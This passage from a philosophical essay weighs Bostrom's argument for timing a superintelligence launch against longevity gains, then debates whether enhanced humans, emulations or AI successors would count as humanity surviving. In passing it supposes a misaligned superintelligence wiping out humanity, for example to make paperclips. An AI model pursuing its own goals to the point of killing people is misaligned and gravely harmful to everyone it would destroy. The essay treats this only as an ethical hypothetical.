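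(1 − *x*) × (1,400 + *W*) > 40 + 0.9 × *W*.

The limit is Bostrom's 97 per cent if *W* is zero, 54 per cent if *W* is 1,400 years, and 18 per cent if *W* is 14,000 years. As *W* grows further, the limit approaches the background risk of 10 per cent. The values are invented, but the limit also falls as *W* grows for anyone who thinks humanity has a fair chance without superintelligence.

Another critic compared Bostrom's gamble with a plan to kill 97 per cent of people for certain so that the remaining 3 per cent could live for 1,400 years. Both give each person the same life expectancy, and almost everyone would find the plan horrifying. Yet the plan would leave about 240 million people to carry on the species, while the gamble has a 97 per cent chance of leaving nobody. Bostrom answered that the 97 per cent figure shows only when life expectancy rises, not that such a risk is acceptable.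 He added that killing people in a lottery may be morally different from allowing technology to advance. That difference may explain why the plan seems worse, but it doesn't make the gamble any better for humanity's survival.

The same critic worried that Bostrom's rule would postpone the launch forever, because people who repeated the calculation each year would get the same delay each time. This objection fails in the basic model, where the launch comes when AI risk falls to a fixed level, so each year of safety progress brings the launch closer. But Bostrom points out that a similar endless delay could happen if the people in charge were always young and healthy enough to prefer waiting.

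Other critics said the calculation leaves out some possibilities. A superintelligence that obeyed a few powerful people might keep everyone else in permanent servitude, which could be worse than death. Better longevity medicine, or freezing the dying in the hope of reviving them later, might save some of the people who would die during a delay. Bostrom agreed that progress in either would be a reason to wait longer, but noted that very few people choose to be frozen and that longevity medicine has advanced slowly. He has left for future work the question of which launch date would be best for humanity's long-term survival.

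## Whether enhanced successors count as human survival

The best launch date for humanity's survival depends partly on what counts as humanity. Suppose a superintelligence arrives safely in 2060 and, by 2300, everyone alive is a computer emulation or has a redesigned body and mind. Some people would call this humanity's greatest success, while others would say humanity had died out. *‘Humanity’*, a philosophical paper about the word, finds no clear agreement on its meaning, even among people who write about extinction.

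### What Bostrom's definition protects

Bostrom's 2002 definition of existential risk deliberately refers to "Earth-originating intelligent life" rather than *Homo sapiens*. In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), he doubts that the biological idea of a species identifies what we have reason to value.

The 2002 paper sorts existential catastrophes into four groups, which the philosopher Philip Højme quotes in a critique of the idea (*Whose Survival?*, 2019). A "bang" is a sudden extinction. In a "crunch", people live on but can never become posthuman. In a "shriek", posthumanity arrives but achieves only a narrow part of what was possible and desirable. In a "whimper", a posthuman civilisation slowly loses nearly everything we value. Three of the four groups are therefore defined by falling short of a good posthuman future, and under this scheme *Homo sapiens* could disappear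 without any existential catastrophe if its successors flourished.

Bostrom lists a badly programmed superintelligence among the bangs, so he doesn't seem to count a superintelligence that killed everyone as the survival of intelligent life. But the wording of his definition could also be used to argue that it counts, because the superintelligence would itself be intelligent and would come from Earth.

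Bostrom's definition favours enhancement before anyone has weighed the evidence. Suppose that a permanent worldwide ban on enhancement carried a 1 per cent chance of extinction, while allowing enhancement carried a 20 per cent chance but otherwise led to a flourishing posthuman world. Someone who wanted to avoid extinction would choose the ban. Under Bostrom's definition, however, the ban makes catastrophe certain, because even the 99 per cent of futures in which people live on count as crunches, so allowing enhancement looks five times safer. *Ripples on the Great Sea of Life*, Beard and Torres's history of existential risk research, describes the field's first wave as built on an explicitly transhumanist worldview.

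A defender could answer that a permanent loss can be terrible even if humanity survives. If humanity had stayed at a medieval level for ever, with perhaps half of all children dying before adulthood, it would not have gone extinct, but people would have missed nearly everything medicine has achieved since. In his 2020 book *The Precipice*, Ord similarly says that preserving humanity for ever as it is now might squander most of its potential. The definition also covers only permanent failure, so a ban that lasted 500 years would not count as a catastrophe if people could still lift it.

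This argument is a reasonable defence of the value judgement, but a poor reason to include it in a definition. A medieval farmer would have welcomed modern medicine by his own standards, whereas people today disagree about whether they have reason to become posthuman. If the definition settles that disagreement, a reader can't tell whether a 20 per cent risk refers to people dying or to people staying as they are.

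### Extinction with and without successors

Émile Torres, writing as Verdoux, supported creating posthumans in 2009 but has since become one of transhumanism's harshest critics. Torres (2023), in *AI and the threat of "human extinction"*, distinguishes three kinds of extinction. In terminal extinction, *Homo sapiens* disappears permanently. In final extinction, it disappears and leaves no successors. In normative extinction, it leaves successors that lack something they ought to have, such as consciousness. If an AI killed everyone to make paperclips, that would be terminal but not final extinction, because the AI would be our successor. It would also be normative extinction, because the AI would lack something our successors ought to have.

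Torres argues that many prominent people who warn about extinction care only about the final and normative kinds. They include transhumanists and longtermists, who give great weight to the distant future. In *The penalty of Adams* (2026), Ćirković replies that most transhumanists don't regard the end of ordinary humanity as necessary, unavoidable or desirable. A person can also think species membership has no special value and still care very much whether an AI kills eight billion people.

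*Four Key Concepts in Existential Health Care Ethics* (Torres, 2025) distinguishes the harm of going extinct from the harm of being extinct. Going extinct would probably involve great suffering and cut short the lives of everyone alive. Being extinct would mean that future people never existed, and Carl Sagan estimated that there could be 500 trillion of them over the next ten million years. The philosopher Derek Parfit compared peace, a war that kills 99 per cent of people and a war that kills everyone. Unlike most people, he saw a larger difference between the two wars than between peace and the first war, because only the second war destroys the whole future.

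Neither reason counts against a peaceful replacement. Suppose the last ordinary humans died contentedly of old age after choosing to have posthuman children. Nobody would have died early, and the future would still be full of people of some kind. Anyone who objects needs a different reason, and Handfield suggests a possible one in *A good exit*. He argues that the main reasons to prolong the species are partial: they come from the particular attachments and projects of the last few generations. He expects impartial reasons eventually to favour ending the species sooner. But a partial reason can still be a good one. A father, for example, can object to someone replacing his daughter with a happier child without first proving that she is better than other children.

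### Four kinds of successor

The table compares two standards, one that requires *Homo sapiens* to survive and one that accepts successors with the right qualities.

| Outcome | If *Homo sapiens* must survive | If suitable successors count |
|---|---|---|
| Descendants gradually become a new species | Extinction, with no clear date | Survival |
| A posthuman minority lives beside ordinary humans | Survival | Survival |
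| Emulations replace biological people | Extinction | Survival, if they are conscious |
| AI systems with no human ancestry replace people | Extinction | Disputed |

*Genetic enhancement, human extinction, and the best interests of posthumanity* (Rueda, 2022) examines the first case. The philosopher Jon Rueda explains that definitions of a species usually combine shared ancestry, similar genomes and the ability to breed together. Heritable changes to DNA, perhaps including genes from other animals, could build up until enhanced and unenhanced people could no longer have viable children together. Enhancement would then have created a new species, and if everyone's descendants belonged to it, *Homo sapiens* would be extinct. Rueda expects this only in the very distant future. Today's methods wouldn't do it, because embryo selection only chooses among genetic variants that people already carry.

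Each generation in this scenario could probably breed with its parents' and children's generations, so nobody could say when humanity ended. When a species disappears by evolving into another, palaeontologists call it pseudoextinction. Ćirković counts such a change as survival if the descendants keep human values, knowledge and creativity. Bostrom's definition also counts it as survival, provided that the descendants flourish. Torres classes it as terminal extinction. Natural evolution is also a problem for anyone who insists that *Homo sapiens* itself must survive. Human-like species have rarely lasted much beyond a million years, so keeping ours unchanged for longer might itself require genetic engineering.

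The second case seems more likely than complete replacement, because many people would refuse radical enhancement. Rueda leaves open whether the two groups would live in peace, or one would dominate or try to destroy the other. Ćirković is more hopeful, because older forms of life often survive alongside new ones. Bacteria flourished after complex cells evolved, and birds diversified alongside mammals. But Neanderthals are a much closer comparison, and they disappeared within several thousand years of modern humans spreading through Europe, leaving only some of their DNA in living people. No other species of the genus *Homo* survives today either, though the causes of the Neanderthals' disappearance are still disputed.

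Some terrible versions of this case would also meet both standards in the table, because *Homo sapiens* and intelligent life would both survive. Torres, for example, imagines posthumans keeping ordinary people in pens like sheep, or in their homes like dogs.

The main question about emulations is whether they would be conscious. Someone who thinks a mind is a pattern of activity would say a person survives when a computer runs the same pattern. Torres reports that Sam Altman was one of 25 people who signed up in 2018 with a company that planned to preserve their brains, and that Altman expected people to be able to digitise minds in his lifetime. But if emulations weren't conscious, they could run laboratories and write poetry in a world where nobody felt anything. Asking them wouldn't tell us, because an accurate emulation would claim to be conscious whether it was or not.

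In his 2010 book *Humanity's End*, Agar argues that uploading is a bad bet because it might kill the person and leave only a convincing machine, while someone who declines can still use other technology to live longer. The bet would be even worse for humanity as a whole. If half the world uploaded and the process turned out to be fatal, the other half could carry on, but if everyone uploaded, no conscious being would be left to discover the mistake.

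AI successors would not descend biologically from humans, but some people would still regard them as our children. The roboticist Hans Moravec cheerfully predicted in *Mind Children* that thinking machines would replace humanity. Google co-founder Larry Page reportedly considers digital life a natural and desirable next step. The philosopher Derek Shiller made what he called a speculative argument that humans should engineer their own extinction so that artificial creatures with better lives could use the planet's resources. Torres cites all three. Asterisk's *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, a reply to Torres's wider criticism, points out that analytic philosophy is full of repugnant thought experiments, so Shiller's paper is weak evidence that anyone plans to do this.

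Robin Hanson argues most directly for counting AI as family. In a passage that Ćirković quotes, he says that future human-level AIs are "literally our descendants" and that natural selection favours instincts to support one's descendants, however strange they are. But those instincts evolved because they spread genes, and an AI would carry none of ours. Even if selection did favour helping such machines, that wouldn't make helping them right. An AI might still inherit human knowledge and values, which is a better reason to count it as a successor. A person who merged with AI would fall somewhere between this case and the previous one.

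Ćirković also dismisses much of the fear of AI as confusing a next step in evolution with the extermination of what came before. He is right that a next step doesn't imply extermination. But Yudkowsky and Soares's argument doesn't depend on that confusion, because it is about an AI's goals.

### Whether people could have a duty to be replaced

Rueda also examines whether humanity ought to bring about its own replacement. Savulescu has argued that parents should choose the child with the best prospects among those they could have. Rueda extends this to the whole species. If posthumans would live far better lives than humans, and if it doesn't matter who enjoys the well-being, humanity should aim to have posthuman descendants. He calls this the principle of the best interests of posthumanity. If each posthuman had twice the well-being of a human, five billion posthumans would have more in total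 than eight billion humans, and a strict utilitarian might accept human extinction to bring that about.

Rueda sets out this argument to reject it, and raises three objections. First, large parts of the population wouldn't cooperate, so the attempt would probably produce a divided society. Second, people alive during the transition would bear heavy burdens for posthumans who might never exist, since a war or an asteroid could end the project halfway. Third, posthumans might not value what we had tried to give them. Bostrom answers this last objection by saying that people already value intelligence, health and long life, and posthumans would have more of them. Rueda replies that transhumanists themselves compare us to chimpanzees trying to imagine human life. He concludes that humanity has no duty to become extinct through enhancement, and that a full programme of posthuman evolution is ethically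 flawed.

The first two objections would be weaker if enhancement became cheap, safe and popular. But the case for extinction would still have a gap, because five billion posthumans and eight billion humans living together would have more total well-being than either group alone. Even a utilitarian would therefore have a reason to end the human line only if humans used resources that posthumans could use better.

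Agar argues against radical enhancement on the grounds that experiences which members of one species rightly value may have no value for members of another. People whose abilities rose far beyond the human range could lose interest in the things that had given their lives meaning. If Musk is right that an AI would find talking to a human like talking to a tree, a mother who thought as fast as that AI might feel the same about her own children. Agar's objection would apply even if the transition itself did no harm. It doesn't apply to a gain of a few IQ points from embryo selection, because that would leave a child well within the human range.

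People survive large changes in what they value, and few adults regret outgrowing their toys. But a child can ask adults whether growing up is worth it, and nobody can yet tell us whether becoming posthuman is. Agar's argument is stronger against transforming existing people than against creating new ones, since a posthuman child would never have had human attachments to lose. It also assumes that staying human is possible. If ordinary humans couldn't survive much longer, an altered humanity that still cared about some of the same things might preserve more of what Agar values than an unaltered one that was about to end.

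### Whose survival and whose values

Højme complains that concern for intelligent life in general ignores who would survive. He imagines an asteroid that will hit Earth in six months, with a few spacecraft as the only escape. He expects the rich, the powerful and the well connected to get most of the seats, much as governments in the Cold War planned to shelter royalty and senior officials. If the passengers founded a successful colony, humanity would have avoided existential catastrophe by Bostrom's definition, even though almost everyone had died. Højme borrows the philosopher Judith Butler's idea that societies treat some lives as "ungrievable", as if losing them were no loss.

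Two plans could reduce existential risk equally yet treat people very differently. But preventing extinction doesn't usually involve choosing who survives. Deflecting an asteroid, for example, would save everyone, including people who could not have paid to escape.

Højme also asks whose values our successors should have. Bostrom admits in *Superintelligence* that no ethical theory has the support of most philosophers. He suggests that a superintelligence could help work out what people would really want, and that people might then review its answer. Højme objects that the outcome would again depend on human judgement, which is fallible and divided. A fallible review could still catch a disastrous mistake, which is why Bostrom wants one. But it couldn't establish which values successors must have to count as ours, and the right-hand column of the table depends on that.

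In *Endgame Philosophy*, Joshua Schuster and Derek Woods criticize the way Bostrom ranks disasters. Bostrom's 2002 paper classes genocide as a "local" risk because it destroys a people rather than the species. He writes that even the worst past catastrophes are "mere ripples on the surface of the great sea of life" from the perspective of humankind as a whole. Schuster and Woods answer that genocide is an existential matter because its perpetrators try to permanently eliminate some ways of being human. They quote Kyle Powys Whyte, a Potawatomi scholar, who says that Indigenous peoples have already endured the ecological collapse, forced relocation and cultural disintegration that others now fear from climate change.

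Bostrom uses his scale of extinction risk to set priorities. His rule of thumb, "maxipok", is to maximise the probability of avoiding existential catastrophe. This weakens the reply that his scale no more measures moral importance than an earthquake's magnitude measures how much its victims matter. Priorities like his can also affect who gets help. Torres reports that the philosopher Nick Beckstead favoured saving lives in rich countries over poor ones, other things being equal, because people in rich countries are better placed to protect the long-term future.

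Schuster and Woods also object to measuring a successful future by its technology and intelligence. They report that Bostrom considers humanity stuck on a "plateau" unless people live much longer, escape most suffering and raise their mental abilities at least two standard deviations above the present human maximum. On a normal curve, the most able of eight billion people would be about six standard deviations above average, so the target would be about eight above average, higher even than Benson-Tilsen's. Schuster and Woods point to the prehistoric paintings at Lascaux, which still move people who have far better technology. This is a good argument against demanding greater intelligence, but not against hoping to end most suffering. They also note that Bostrom's existential risks leave out the extinction of animals.

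### The reply that survival comes first

Ćirković defends the study of existential risk in a combative review of two books critical of transhumanism. He mainly argues that no future, good or bad, is possible unless people manage these risks, because extinction prevents all further choices. Justice, art and cultural diversity all need someone to be alive. If humanity died out in 2100, it could not make amends for past genocides or decide against becoming posthuman.

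Ćirković's argument is a good answer to anyone who thinks extinction is a distraction, but it doesn't establish how much people should give up to make extinction slightly less likely. Breathing is necessary for everything else a person does, yet nobody spends all day making it safer. If Sagan's 500 trillion future people count as much as people alive today, reducing the risk of extinction by one in a billion saves 500,000 lives on average, which is better than saving 100,000 people for certain. The argument doesn't show that they do count equally, and someone who rejects what Rakić calls the "survival-at-any-cost bias" can still agree that people must survive before they can do anything else.

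The same reasoning supports part of Schuster and Woods's complaint. Genocide ends all further choices for the people it destroys, just as extinction would for everyone. Extinction would be a larger loss, but that doesn't make genocide a minor one for the people who suffer it.

The argument supports only the half of Bostrom's definition that concerns extinction. If humanity stayed as it is, it would still have choices, including whether to enhance itself later. Ćirković also doubts that humanity could stay as it is, because he thinks evolution will continue whatever people decide. He asks what a liberal society of unenhanced people would do about a fanatic with a weapon of mass destruction. Much the same worry led Walker to propose creating posthumans, and Ćirković gives no new evidence that ordinary safeguards would fail.
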